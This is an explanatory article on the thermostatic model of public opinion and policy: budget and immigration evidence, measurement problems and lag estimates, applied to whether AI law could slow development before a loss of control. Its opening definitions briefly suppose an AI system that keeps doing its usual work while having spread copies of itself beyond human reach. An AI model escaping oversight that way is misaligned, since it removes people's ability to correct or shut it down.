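# Thermostatic models of public opinion and policy: how long policy takes to follow voters, and what that means for AI

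## Basic terms and how opinion and policy are measured

The thermostatic model is a theory in political science about how public opinion and government policy affect each other over time. In this model, voters want more or less of some policy than they have, government adjusts, and the demand for change then eases or reverses. Political scientists have tested it mostly on public budgets and the general size of government. It is also relevant to how long the law would take to slow AI development if a majority of citizens wanted that, and whether the law could come too late.

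*Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer prevent or reverse a loss of control. It may come before the loss is visible, for example if a system still does its usual work but has already spread copies of itself beyond anyone's reach. Policy follows opinion "too late" if the delay between a change in opinion and a change in law is longer than the time left before the point of no return. Estimates of that delay depend heavily on what a researcher counts as a change in each.

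### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a 16-degree room signals for heat until the room reaches 20. If the room overshoots to 23, the thermostat signals for cooling. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to the thermostat and policymakers to the furnace or air conditioner. When citizens want more defence spending than they have, they tell pollsters so, legislators raise the budget, and as spending nears the level people want, fewer of them ask for more. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, point out that this requires little knowledge from the public, just as a person adjusting the heating needs to know only that the room is too hot or too cold, not its temperature.

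The idea behind the thermostatic model predates the term. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, traced it to two sources from the 1960s, David Easton's account of the political system, in which government decisions influence the public's later demands, and Karl Deutsch's models of political control. In 1961, V. O. Key compared public opinion to a system of dikes, which limits the range of possible policies without determining the exact policy.

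Wlezien's model has three quantities. P is policy, such as the amount of defence spending or the strictness of AI law. P\* is the *preferred level of policy*: how much of it the public wants, which researchers usually place at the position of the median citizen, the person with half the public on either side. R is the *relative preference*: whether the public wants more or less than it now has. In theory,

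R = P\* − P

so that a change in R equals the change in P\* minus the change in P. R rises if people come to want more, and it also rises if government cuts back. It falls when government does more, even if nobody has had a change of heart. Wlezien did not suppose that citizens carry a budget figure in their heads, which would "border on the absurd", only that some people want more than others. Nor do surveys and budgets share a unit in which anyone could do the subtraction, so researchers estimate the strength of each link from data.

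The loop has two links. *Public responsiveness* is the change in the public's relative preference after policy changes. *Policy responsiveness* is the change in policy after the public's preferences change. The AI question is mostly about policy responsiveness, but public responsiveness matters too. Soroka and Wlezien (2009) argue in their book chapter *The Thermostatic Model* that if people did not notice what government did, their stated preferences would contain little meaningful information, and even a politician eager to please them would learn little from the polls.

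Opinion can reach policy by *selection*, when it changes which party or candidates hold office, or by *adaptation*, when policy changes without a change of party in power, mainly because officials anticipate what voters will do. Adaptation can be faster, because an official can respond the week a poll comes out, while selection requires an election and then time for the winners to take their seats and legislate. How hard officials try to follow opinion depends partly on *salience*, the weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. For example, legislators have little reason to act quickly for a voter who tells a pollster that AI should slow down but votes based on grocery prices.

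### Measuring opinion

Surveys almost never ask people for their preferred level of policy, as Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) note in *What moves (spending) mood?* Few people could say how many billions the army should get, so pollsters ask about change instead. Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an academic survey of Americans, has asked whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on areas including education, health and defence. *Net support* is the percentage saying government does too little minus the percentage saying it does too much. If 60 percent say too little and 15 percent say too much, net support is +45.

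Wlezien reported that between a quarter and a half of respondents chose "about the right amount", depending on the subject and the year. The median citizen is therefore often in that middle group, and the raw answers do not show which way that person leans. Subtracting the share of respondents on one side of the group from the share on the other gives an indication.

Two invented survey questions show what this kind of measure does and does not measure. One is "Is government doing too little, too much or about the right amount to restrict the development of advanced AI?" The other is "Should companies need a government licence before they train the most powerful AI models?" Suppose 100 people each have a preferred level of strictness, from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). Fifteen want 2, twenty want 4, thirty want 6, twenty want 8 and fifteen want 10. A licence requirement rates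 6, and everyone who wants at least 6 says yes to it. The law then grows stricter, while all 100 people keep the same preferences.

| Strictness of current law | Too little | About right | Too much | Net support | Yes to a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 0 | +85 | 65 |
| 6 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 65 | −50 | 65 |

Net support falls by 135 points even though nobody's preference changes, because the respondents are comparing that preference with a law that has changed. The licence question doesn't refer to current law, and 65 people say yes throughout. Answers to an absolute question like this one need not change when policy changes, but in practice they can. Once a licensing law exists, some people may warm to it because it is familiar, or turn against it because of the party that passed it.

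In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) work through a similar case with two parties. They put one party's policies at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other's at 70, and divide a public with fixed views into equal thirds: people to the left of both parties, people between them and people to the right of both. Nobody can answer "about right". While the left party governs, only the left third (33.3 percent) wants government to do more. When the right party takes over and moves policy to 70, the middle third also wants more, which raises the figure to 66.7 percent. A journalist who reported that Americans had changed their minds about government would be wrong, because their poll answers changed but their views did not. If some people are satisfied and policy moves gradually after an election, the jumps smooth out into slow cycles.

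This complicates any measurement of delay. Net support may rise because government has cut back, and a researcher who measures the delay from that point is timing the response to a change of mind that never happened. A weak first law may lower net support, so that government seems to have met the demand while policy is still well short of P\*. The lag then seems shorter than it is. The opposite error occurs when government keeps pace with a rising P\*. R stays flat, so there is no visible shift to explain. The quick responses are therefore missing from the data, and the slow ones that remain make government look slower than it is overall.

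The zero point of net support is also unreliable. Americans answer very differently when asked about "welfare" than when asked about "the poor". Van Hauwaert and colleagues add that the standard questions let respondents ask for more of everything without accepting a tax rise or a cut elsewhere. A reading of +45 therefore shows which way opinion leans, but not how far policy is from P\*. Year-to-year changes in the reading, with the wording held constant, are better evidence than its level.

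*Policy mood* is James Stimson's index, built from many survey questions, of the public's general wish for more or less government. Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, describes it as a measure of left/right preferences over policy choices and estimates it for 1952 to 2011. Few questions were asked unchanged throughout that period, so Stimson compares each question only with its own results in other years. If 50 percent gave the liberal answer to a question in one year and 55 percent in another, the question contributes a ratio of 1.1 between those years. The index averages these ratios across questions, giving more weight to questions whose results rise and fall with the others.

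Mood is largely a relative measure, so it too can fall because government has done more. Wlezien found that average net support for social spending tracked Stimson's series almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Mood is also an average over issues that only partly move together. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.55 between pairs of issues when they compared net support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1973 to 2019. Opinion on some subjects, including abortion, hardly follows the general mood.

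The mood index covers many issues, which makes it useful for studying the size of government but awkward for studying a new issue. Pooling many questions removes much of the random error in any one poll, so a swing in mood is unlikely to be a fluke. But if the public turned sharply against fast AI development while its general preference for more or less government stayed the same, mood would barely change. A researcher who used mood to measure how long AI laws took to follow opinion might therefore date the shift in opinion years too late, making the lag look shorter than it was. Or they might date it from an earlier swing over taxes and welfare that had nothing to do with AI, making the lag look longer.

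Absolute questions, like the invented one about licences, ask about a policy without mentioning the current one. They suit AI fairly well, since people argue about specific measures such as a licence or a pause. But they don't measure P\*, because a person who supports a licence may prefer a ban, or may prefer something milder and see a licence as better than nothing. Researchers who need P\* generally use a proxy. For defence, Wlezien used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, reasoning that people who felt more threatened would want more defence whatever the current budget.

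Absolute questions also make it hard to date when a majority formed. Pollsters often write them only after an issue has reached the news, so the first poll may find a majority that formed earlier, in which case the measured lag is too short. On an unfamiliar subject, though, people may give an opinion simply because they were asked. A majority of that sort puts little pressure on officials, and counting the lag from its first appearance makes government seem slow to meet a demand that few voters were yet making.

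### Measuring policy

Budgets are the most convenient record of what government does because legislatures set them every year, in money, under headings that can match survey questions. Wlezien found that the headings matched the questions closely for health, education and the environment, but had to use judgement for welfare and big cities. The study measured the yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation, in appropriations, which are the authority to spend that Congress grants. Appropriations show a response sooner than the money agencies actually spend, because Congress may grant the money for a warship in one year and the navy may pay the shipyard over several more.

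Budgets as a whole also favour short lags. A legislature has to set them every year, whether or not voters are pressing for change, and it can add two percent to an existing programme without settling questions of principle. A law restricting AI development has no annual deadline, and it may need a new regulator, new definitions and a majority willing to vote for the whole law. So a lag of about a year in budgets is weak evidence that AI law would follow public opinion within a year.

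Counting important laws comes closer to measuring the kind of action at issue. Researchers list the major statutes a legislature has passed, mark each as an expansion or a contraction of government, and add up the results. The count includes regulation and civil rights laws, which budgets mostly miss. But it depends on someone's judgement of which laws were important, and in its simplest form it gives a statute that remade an industry the same weight as one that only drew publicity. Researchers can also underestimate the lag if they treat a weak first statute as the response, or overestimate it if they ignore the agency rules and small amendments that came before the famous law.

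A third approach is to build a scale from a large number of laws. Caughey and Warshaw, in *The Dynamics of State Policy Liberalism, 1936-2014*, used data on 148 policies to produce the first yearly measure of how liberal each American state's policies were. They inferred a state's overall position from its pattern of policies in a given year, much as examiners infer ability from many answers, some of which separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others do.

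A scale of this kind covers existing law, including statutes unchanged for decades, so it moves slowly. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017) compares public opinion in the states with state policy and describes large shifts as the accumulation of small responses over many years. That slowness comes partly from politics and partly from how policy is measured. A single statute halting the training of the largest AI models would matter a great deal to the world but would hardly shift an index of 148 policies. Long lags on such a scale are good evidence about the general direction of state law, but much poorer evidence about how fast a legislature could act on one urgent issue.

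### Four dates

A *lag* is the time between a shift in opinion and a stated share or stage of the policy response. The term is of little use unless both the start and the end are dated. Writers on public opinion and AI law can easily confuse four dates: when opinion shifted, when a law was enacted, when it took effect and when it was enforced.

The legal dates can be years apart, as they were for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. President Obama signed it in March 2010, but the requirement that most people hold insurance took effect in January 2014. People who went without it first paid the penalty with the tax returns they filed in 2015. A researcher studying when Congress responded would therefore use 2010, but one studying when the requirement began to cost people money would use 2015.

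The shift in opinion is harder to date than the other three events because no official record marks it. In a hypothetical case, support for slowing AI stands at 40 percent and begins to rise in year 0, passes 50 percent in year 3 and levels off at 65 percent in year 6. The legislature enacts a law in year 8, the law enters into force in year 10, and a regulator first stops a company from training a model in year 11.

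| Start of the clock | Enactment, year 8 | Entry into force, year 10 | Enforcement, year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support begins to rise, year 0 | 8 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| Support passes half, year 3 | 5 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| Support levels off, year 6 | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The same events can give a lag of anywhere from two to eleven years, depending on which start and end dates suit the question. For loss of control, the relevant end date is the day AI development actually slows. That day is usually closer to a law's enforcement than to its enactment, but companies may change their plans once a law looks certain to pass, well before any regulator can fine them. They may instead speed up to finish a project before the rules apply.

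The start date is more a matter of judgement. Counting from the first rise in support captures the whole political process, but it treats years when most voters did not yet want the law as government delay. The date when support passed half is the more natural choice here, because the question is what happens once a majority wants AI slowed. However, this leaves out the years the majority took to form, which also use up time before the point of no return.

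### Tracking opinion without matching it

A short lag is worth little if policy stops in the wrong place. *Congruence* is a match between policy and what the public wants, as distinct from movement in the same direction. Political scientists separate the two with an equation that goes back to work by Christopher Achen in the 1970s:

P = a + B P\*

Here B is how much policy rises when the preferred level rises by one unit, and a is a constant that shifts policy up or down whatever the public wants. Other influences, such as lobbying or a recession, scatter the actual results around the line. Policy is fully congruent with opinion if a is 0, B is 1 and there is no scatter, but it is responsive as long as B is greater than 0.

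Take the strictness scale for AI law again, with a = 1 and B = 0.5.

| Preferred level, P\* | Policy, P | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |

In this example, the law gets stricter whenever the public wants it to, and the correlation between opinion and policy is 1. But policy falls short of opinion at each of these levels, and the gap grows as the public becomes more worried. With a = −2 and B = 1, the law would move point for point with opinion but always be two points too lenient. A researcher who recorded only the direction of change would miss the shortfall in both countries.

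The equation describes where policy ends up. Researchers often measure how fast it gets there by the *half-life*, the time it takes for half of the eventual policy response to occur. Suppose that in the country with a = 1 and B = 0.5, the preferred level jumps from 4 to 8 and stays there. Policy will eventually rise from 3 to 5, so half of the response is one point. If legislators close a tenth of the remaining distance each year, the law reaches a strictness of 4 after about six and a half years and 4.5 after about thirteen. Policy levels off at 5, so if preventing a loss of control required a strictness of 6, this government would never reach it, even though a majority had wanted more than that from the start.

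## How the public reacts when policy changes

If a majority of voters wants AI development slowed, legislators will feel pressure only for as long as those voters keep asking. The thermostatic model predicts that voters will keep asking until government acts, and will ask for less once it has. Public opinion on American defence spending fits this prediction closely. The prediction fits less well where people hear little about what government is doing, and on some issues there is no sign of this pattern.

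### From the equation to an estimate

Because relative preference is R = P\* − P, its change from one year to the next is

ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

where Δ means the change since last year. Suppose that on the scale of strictness for AI law, the preferred level rises from 6 to 7 while the law itself goes from 2 to 4. R falls from 4 to 3. Pollsters would find less demand for a stricter law in a year when people had come to want a stricter law.

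Polls and budgets share no unit, so Wlezien estimated a looser version:

ΔR = g₀ + g₁ΔP\* + g₂ΔP + e

Here g₁ and g₂ are the strengths of the two influences on R, g₀ is the change in R in a year when neither P\* nor P changes, and e is the unexplained remainder. If R, P\* and P were all measured in the same unit, g₁ would be 1 and g₂ would be −1. Otherwise, the theory predicts only that g₁ is positive and g₂ is negative. A negative g₂ is the thermostatic response, in which people ask for less when they get more.

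Surveys don't measure P\*, but leaving it out would bias the estimate. If a foreign threat makes people want a bigger army and Congress pays for one, net support may hardly change. A researcher who looked only at polls and budgets might conclude that the public had not noticed the increase. For defence, Wlezien used net dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for P\*, based on a survey that asked people to rate the country from −5 to +5. For social programmes, he used people's expectations for the economy over the next five years, because earlier research had found that Americans become more liberal when they are optimistic about it. A researcher studying AI law might try the share of people who expect AI to do serious harm.

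### Defence and social spending

The defence data cover 1977 to 1991, which gives 15 yearly observations. Wlezien's estimate was:

Change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (change in net dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in net dislike last year) − 2.70 × (percentage change in real defence appropriations)

The equation accounts for 84 percent of the variation in the yearly changes. Each extra percent on the defence budget, after inflation, lowered net support by 2.7 points. With feelings about the Soviet Union unchanged, the equation gives these results:

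| Real change in defence appropriations | Change in net support |
|---|---|
| 0% | +11.5 |
| +4.3% | 0 |
| +10% | −15.5 |

The middle row comes from dividing 11.53 by 2.70. Congress had to raise the defence budget by about 4.3 percent a year to stop demand for more spending from growing, because the amount people wanted kept rising even when the threat did not. Wlezien suspected that people want more of most things as they get richer. If net dislike of the Soviet Union had also risen by 10 points in one year, Congress would have needed an increase of 6.7 percent that year and 6.5 percent the next.

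Officials also respond to opinion. If Congress raises the budget when people ask for more, high net support will tend to coincide with large increases, which pushes the coefficient up towards zero. Considering this bias alone, the true reaction is more likely to be stronger than −2.70 than weaker.

Fifteen observations are very few for an equation with four estimated numbers, and the period includes the unusual military build-up of the early 1980s. When Wlezien dropped the two years with the largest increases, the coefficient was still −2.46. Adding data from 1974 to 1976 changed it to −2.26. The exact strength of the reaction is uncertain, but its direction doesn't depend on a couple of unusual years.

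The public also reacted quickly to changes in defence spending, within weeks or months. The General Social Survey interviews people between February and April, some months after Congress has normally settled the defence budget. Roper, a commercial pollster, asked the same question in December, and its results already showed most of the reaction that appeared in the spring. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had earlier found no reaction, partly because they averaged polls from the whole year, which mixed answers given before and after the budget decision.

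The public reacted much less to social spending. Wlezien pooled data on five areas (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) over the same 15 years and compared opinion on each with its own budget. Only welfare showed a reliable reaction. Opinion did react to total spending across the five areas, with a coefficient of −0.18. This means a 10 percent increase in social spending would lower net support by 1.8 points, compared with 27 points for the same increase in defence. People seem to have known that President Reagan was cutting "social programs" without knowing which ones. The reaction to total social spending was stronger among better-educated people, while the reaction to defence budgets was similar at every level of education. Opinion on crime, foreign aid and space exploration showed no reliable reaction to spending.

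A similar pattern appears for government as a whole. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) cites *The Macro Polity*, a book by Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson, which found a correlation of −0.76 between how liberal each administration's policies were and the change in policy mood during its time in office. Lyndon Johnson's full term had the most liberal policies and the largest conservative swing in mood. The correlation rests on few cases because each administration is a single observation, but it covers laws as well as budgets.

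### How people learn what government has done

Hardly anyone reads a budget, so Soroka and Wlezien argue that people react to defence spending because they hear about it in the news. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast episode about their book *Information and Democracy*, describes their evidence. They collected coverage going back to 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations, and used a computer to find sentences that contained a word about budgets, a word about a policy area and a word for "up" or "down". For each fiscal year, they subtracted the number of "down" sentences from the number of "up" sentences to measure what an ordinary news consumer would have heard. The software made many mistakes on single sentences, but its yearly totals agreed closely with those from a second method, in which people coded a sample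 and a program was trained to reproduce their coding.

Soroka and Wlezien found that news coverage of defence, welfare and health followed actual spending, and that opinion followed coverage. They did not find this for education or the environment, and environmental coverage was a poor guide to spending at every outlet they examined. This matters for AI because most people have heard of the environment as an issue and many care about it, yet the news gave them little idea of what government was spending on it.

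Soroka and Wlezien often found that people responded, with some delay, to coverage that had built up over several years. They had expected people to update their views on each year's news. The quick reaction to defence budgets may therefore be unusual, and people may take longer to form an impression of a policy that gets less attention. Democrats, Republicans and independents generally moved in parallel, even though many got their news from different channels.

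People also need to know which government is responsible. Soroka (2017), in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*, presented estimates from work with Wlezien on 13 countries, using surveys from four years between 1985 and 2006. Where power was relatively centralised, an increase in government spending equal to one percent of GDP lowered net support for spending by 2.33 points. The drop was 1.95 points at a medium level of federalism and 0.17 at a high level, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Soroka's example of a high federalism score is Norway, which is not a federation, so the measure probably captures how widely a country divides authority between levels of government in general. Where regional and national governments both regulate AI, people might find it hard to tell how strict the law has become.

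The press also has to be free enough to report accurately. In survey data from 27 countries, Soroka and colleagues found that people's preference for more or less welfare spending responded to actual spending only where the media faced few limits, and they found the same for health and pensions. The pattern did not hold when they replaced press freedom with a measure of general political freedom, which makes it more likely that news coverage was the cause.

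### Immigration, a test outside the budget

Spending is an easy case for the thermostatic model because a budget has a size that can be reported in a headline. Immigration policy is closer to AI law because it consists of rules that people cannot easily add up. It has become one of the main subjects of recent research on the model. In January 2025 the political scientist Alexander Kustov wrote about the model for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. He described an endless cycle in which governments act and the public then wants the opposite.

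American opinion has recently followed that cycle. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration climbed to 55 percent in 2024, under President Biden, and dropped to 30 percent in 2025, after President Trump returned to office and tightened policy. Among Republicans, Fortune (2025) reported, the share fell from 88 to 48 percent in a year, and nearly four in ten now wanted to keep immigration at its current level. The thermostatic model predicts this kind of shift among people who have got much of the policy they wanted.

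Some Americans also seem to have changed their minds about immigration itself. Fortune reported that the share who called immigration a good thing rose from 64 to 79 percent. That question doesn't refer to current policy, so people with fixed views should have given the same answer in both years.

Perceptions may also matter more than the details of policy. Good Authority's *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration* points out that many Americans saw the Biden administration as more favourable to immigration, although it had taken both restrictive and liberal measures. Dennison and Kustov (2024) suggest that the public might react thermostatically to the direction of the party system as well as to particular policies.

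Studies of immigration law in Europe have given the model less support. Kustov (2022) found that major changes to immigration legislation in 24 European countries over forty years did not shift public concern about immigration within those countries. For *Era of mass migration*, Hartzell (2025) and a team of coders classified 570 immigration bills from Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, including those that never became law, as supportive, neutral or restrictive. The balance of bills in one year had no measurable effect on attitudes in the next. The analysis had only 57 observations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

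People may not react to a policy change because they never hear about it, as Hartzell's check of the German press suggests. Legislators proposed twelve immigration bills in Germany in 2014, and news articles mentioned only two of them by name, one 37 times and the other three times. Six of the others became law without being mentioned by name. Researchers who did find a thermostatic response on immigration in Europe often used the number of asylum seekers, or decisions on their claims, as a stand-in for policy. People can see new arrivals on television, but most statutes pass without their knowledge. If AI is similar, demand for restrictions might depend more on accidents and lost jobs than on changes in the law.

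### Issues that divide the parties, and issues that don't

Atkinson and colleagues think people need even less information than Soroka and Wlezien suppose. In what they call the implied thermostat, citizens need to know only which party holds the White House and that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans less (except on defence). They infer the direction of policy from that. Atkinson and colleagues give the Affordable Care Act as an example. Its requirement to hold insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw the law as decisively liberal because a Democratic president championed it and almost all the votes for it came from Democrats.

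The inference works only where the parties regularly take opposite sides, so Atkinson and colleagues sort issues into three types. Opinion on partisan issues, such as taxes and the regulation of business, should behave thermostatically. On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration and national parks, people learn nothing about policy from a change of president, so opinion may drift or stay the same but should not swing against the party in power. On cultural shifts, such as equal rights for women, opinion moves in one direction for decades regardless of who governs.

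Coggins and colleagues tested this in their earlier paper. For each issue, they averaged how far opinion moved away from the president's party each year. Opinion moved away on 20 of 21 partisan issues, and the movement was statistically significant on 11. They found no significant movement away on the ten nonpartisan issues. Support for equality, measured separately for race, women and gay people, rose by about four to seven points a decade.

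The swings on partisan issues were mostly small. Opinion on business regulation, perhaps the closest of these issues to AI law, moved away from the president's party by 0.41 points a year, or a little over three points in an eight-year presidency. A shift of that size could create a majority in an evenly divided public, but would barely reduce a majority of 65 percent.

Coggins and colleagues assigned issues to types by judgement, and they concede that their results therefore illustrate a pattern more than they formally test it. Issues can also change type. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* attributes an earlier change in Americans' racial attitudes to Trump's polarising first presidency and the prominence of racial justice as an issue. It links the trends since 2021 to falling media attention, and suggests that opinion on race and immigration may now be thermostatic.

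Researchers also disagree about why the public does not react to policy changes on some issues. Soroka and Wlezien expect people to react on issues they care about. Coggins and colleagues reply that voters care a great deal about crime and Social Security but do not react to policy changes on them, because the parties' positions do not differ in obvious ways. In the Niskanen Center interview, Soroka and Wlezien accepted that the president's party has its own effect on opinion, but said that spending and news coverage still had an effect after they had allowed for it. The two accounts are compatible if people rely on specific news when they have it and on the president's party when they don't.

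The three types give different predictions about how long demand for AI limits would last:

| Type of issue | Demand after a law passes | Demand after a change of president |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Falls, especially if the party known for regulation passed it | Falls if that party takes office, rises if it leaves |
| Nonpartisan | No regular swing | No regular swing |
| Cultural shift | Can keep rising | Little affected |

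Advocates of AI limits might prefer the bottom row, but a rise of four to seven points a decade would take a long time to turn a minority into a majority. Where AI belongs in the table depends largely on whether the parties divide over it.

### If government does nothing

With no change in policy, the thermostat equation reduces to ΔR = ΔP\*, so demand changes only if people change what they want, and doesn't fade with time alone. Wlezien's estimates for defence are consistent with this. If the budget had been frozen and the threat unchanged, net support would have risen by 11.5 points a year rather than faded, though not for long, since net support cannot exceed 100.

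Proposals do not seem to satisfy public demand for policy either. Wlezien found that people reacted to the amounts Congress appropriated, not the amounts in budget requests. Hartzell's results for immigration bills suggest the same. Some news coverage discusses what government may do next year, and Soroka thinks the public may partly be reacting to changes that have not happened yet, though he does not think this is the main pattern. A year of hearings and draft bills on AI would probably leave most of the public's demand for AI policy in place.

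Public demand for a policy can fall without any new law, because people may become less worried about the problem. A 10-point drop in dislike of the Soviet Union lowered net support for defence spending by 12.6 points over two years. Some worries and hopes also fade by themselves. In Wlezien's data, almost half of the effect of economic optimism on social spending preferences had gone a year later. Demand can also fall when another need becomes more pressing. When a greater Soviet threat made people want more defence spending, their net support for social programmes fell slightly, though nobody had improved those programmes. A war or recession might similarly reduce demand for limits on AI.

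On a partisan issue, an election alone may shift public opinion. Coggins and colleagues note that opinion reacts to the party in power even when the government is not acting. Demand for regulation could therefore fall after a party with a reputation for regulating business wins the White House, before it has passed any laws.

The claim that demand stays high until government acts is right as a starting assumption, provided people stay worried and the issue has not become partisan. The claim concerns the direction of opinion, not the salience of the issue.

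### If government passes a weak law

A weak law is a greater risk to sustained pressure if people think it is stronger than it is. In the earlier strictness-scale example, the public prefers a level of 6 and the law is at 2. A much-publicised act might move the law only to 3 while people believe it is at 5.

| | Actual law | Law as people see it | Demand, R | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
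| Just after it | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Once people learn how weak it is | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Just after the act, three-quarters of the demand has gone, although the act has closed only a quarter of the gap.

Direct tests of whether the public reacts to a policy decision or to its results are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from Wlezien, who found a reaction to appropriations but no separate reaction to outlays, the money that agencies go on to spend. An AI act might similarly lower demand for regulation as soon as it passed, even if regulators took years to enforce it or never did.

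Wlezien also found that people reacted to the size of a budget change as well as its direction. A small increase only slightly reduced demand for more spending. If people judged AI laws as accurately as they judged defence budgets, a weak law would do little to reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

The public probably could not judge AI laws as well as defence budgets. A defence budget has a percentage attached, while the strength of an AI act may depend on definitions, exemptions and the number of inspectors. Without such a number, more people might judge the act by the party that passed it, as they did with the Affordable Care Act. The risk that people overestimate an act and ask for less regulation is greatest when it gets heavy coverage and comes from a party known for regulation. An obscure law would carry less risk, because people who have not heard of it have no reason to ask for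 less.

Demand could recover as people learned how little the act did, or as AI gave them more to worry about. The defence estimates give a rough idea of the second process. A 10 percent budget increase lowers net support by 27 points, while the steady growth in what people want adds 11.5 points a year. With no further increases, net support returns to its old level in a little over two years. Nobody has measured an equivalent rate for AI. If it were similar, supporters of a stronger law could lose about two years of public pressure after a weak one passed.

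## How closely policy follows opinion

Demand for a stricter law slows AI development only if legislators act on it. In the United States, policy has moved in the same direction as public opinion more often than against it, especially after large and lasting shifts in opinion. But many changes that majorities favour never happen, and political scientists disagree about whose opinions influence policy most.

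### When opinion shifts

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, gathered survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 significant shifts in opinion and checked which way policy moved in each case, up to about a year after the later poll.

| What policy did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Moved the same way as opinion | 43% |
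| Moved the opposite way | 22% |
| Did not change | 33% |
| Unclear | 2% |

When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as public opinion 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. After opinion shifts of 6 or 7 points, policy moved the same way only a little more than half the time, but after shifts of 20 points or more it did so in about nine cases out of ten. Policy also followed opinion more often on salient issues and when opinion stayed at its new level.

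Large shifts are rare, though. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) counted 556 significant shifts in a larger collection of polls. Nearly half were smaller than 10 points, and only 13 percent reached 20 points or more, usually over many years. A majority for slowing AI could therefore form without the kind of shift that policy has reliably followed. A rise in support from 45 to 52 percent would be enough, but after shifts of that size policy followed opinion little more often than it would have by chance.

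The 43 percent figure is more useful than the 66 percent for judging whether voters could prevent a loss of control, because a government that does nothing has not slowed AI. The figure may be slightly too low, since some laws probably passed after the one-year limit. It may also be too high, because Page and Shapiro recorded only the direction of policy, so a trivial step counted as a match just as a major reform did.

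### How budgets respond

Wlezien's equation for policy responsiveness deals with amounts as well as directions:

ΔPₜ = a + B Rₜ₋₁ + γZₜ₋₁ + eₜ

ΔPₜ is the change in policy in year t, usually a change in spending. Rₜ₋₁ is the public's relative preference in the year before, which researchers measure by net support, and B is the extra spending that follows from each extra point of it. Z stands for other influences, mainly which party holds office, and γ for their strength. The constant a is the change to expect when R and Z are both zero, and e is again the unexplained remainder. (This a and B are not the ones in the earlier equation for congruence.)

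In this equation, the *level* of demand produces a *change* in policy. If nothing else affects the budget, it should rise every year that people want more spending and stop rising once they are satisfied.

The equation uses R from the previous year because Congress makes most of its decisions about a fiscal year during the year before. Researchers therefore build a one-year delay into the equation to match the budget calendar. An equation with a single lag would not capture further spending that arrived in the third or fourth year.

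Soroka and Wlezien estimated the equation for six areas of American spending between 1976 and 2002, as part of a comparison of three countries. Dividing their estimates by the average budget for each area gives the yearly response to 10 extra points of net support:

| Area | Extra spending, billions of 1996 dollars | Share of average budget |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 4.7 | 1.5% |
| Welfare | 3.8 | 3.8% |
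| Health | 5.5 | 7.6% |
| Education | 1.7 | 4.2% |
| Environment | 1.2 | 5.6% |
| Big cities | 0.5 (not reliable) | 4.1% |

Wlezien's study of nine areas also covered crime, foreign aid and space exploration, the three areas where the public had not reliably reacted to spending. He found no reliable policy response to opinion in them either. Soroka and Wlezien expect the two kinds of response to go together, because politicians gain little by following opinion on subjects where voters won't notice.

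In another version of the equation, Soroka and Wlezien multiply R by salience, which ranges from 0 to 1. With the same net support, an issue with a salience of 0.1 would get a tenth of the response that an issue with a salience of 1 would get.

The president's party had a large effect of its own. At the same level of net support, the yearly change in defence spending was about $12 billion lower under Democratic presidents than under Republicans. Net support would have had to be 26 points higher to make up the difference.

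The American estimates are less certain than they look in the table, because they rest on only 25 yearly observations and can change with the choice of variables and spending measure. When Soroka and Wlezien included the national debt among the other influences, the estimated response on defence shrank by more than four-fifths, and neither defence nor education showed a reliable response. They left debt out of their preferred version because it was closely tied to which party had held power, and because including it implied, implausibly, that higher debt led to more social spending. When they used appropriations instead of money spent, the defence result held even with debt included.

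On welfare and health, politicians seem to have followed public opinion about each area. On education and the environment, they seem to have followed the public's general appetite for social spending, and opinion about the area itself made no measurable difference. If AI were like the environment, legislators would regulate it more when voters wanted more government overall, almost regardless of what voters thought about AI.

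### Other countries

In Britain, spending reliably followed opinion on defence and health but not on education or transport. In Canada, it did so on welfare and health but not on defence, education, the environment or transport. Soroka and Wlezien had expected a weaker response in both countries than in the United States, where Congress can rewrite or reject what the president proposes. In a parliamentary system with single-party government, the cabinet controls the agenda, and the legislature can do little to correct the cabinet short of bringing it down.

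British ministers seem to have chosen which demands to meet. Their total domestic spending followed average net support, but spending on individual programmes mostly did not. A government with that much discretion could satisfy a general wish for more regulation without regulating AI.

Soroka and Wlezien also estimated how quickly demand fades once government starts to meet it. They multiplied B by the strength of the public's reaction to spending, which gives the share of a new demand that disappears each year.

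| Country | Share of demand that disappears each year | Half-life of demand |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 2 years |
| Britain | 29% | 2 years |
| Canada | 9% | 7 years |

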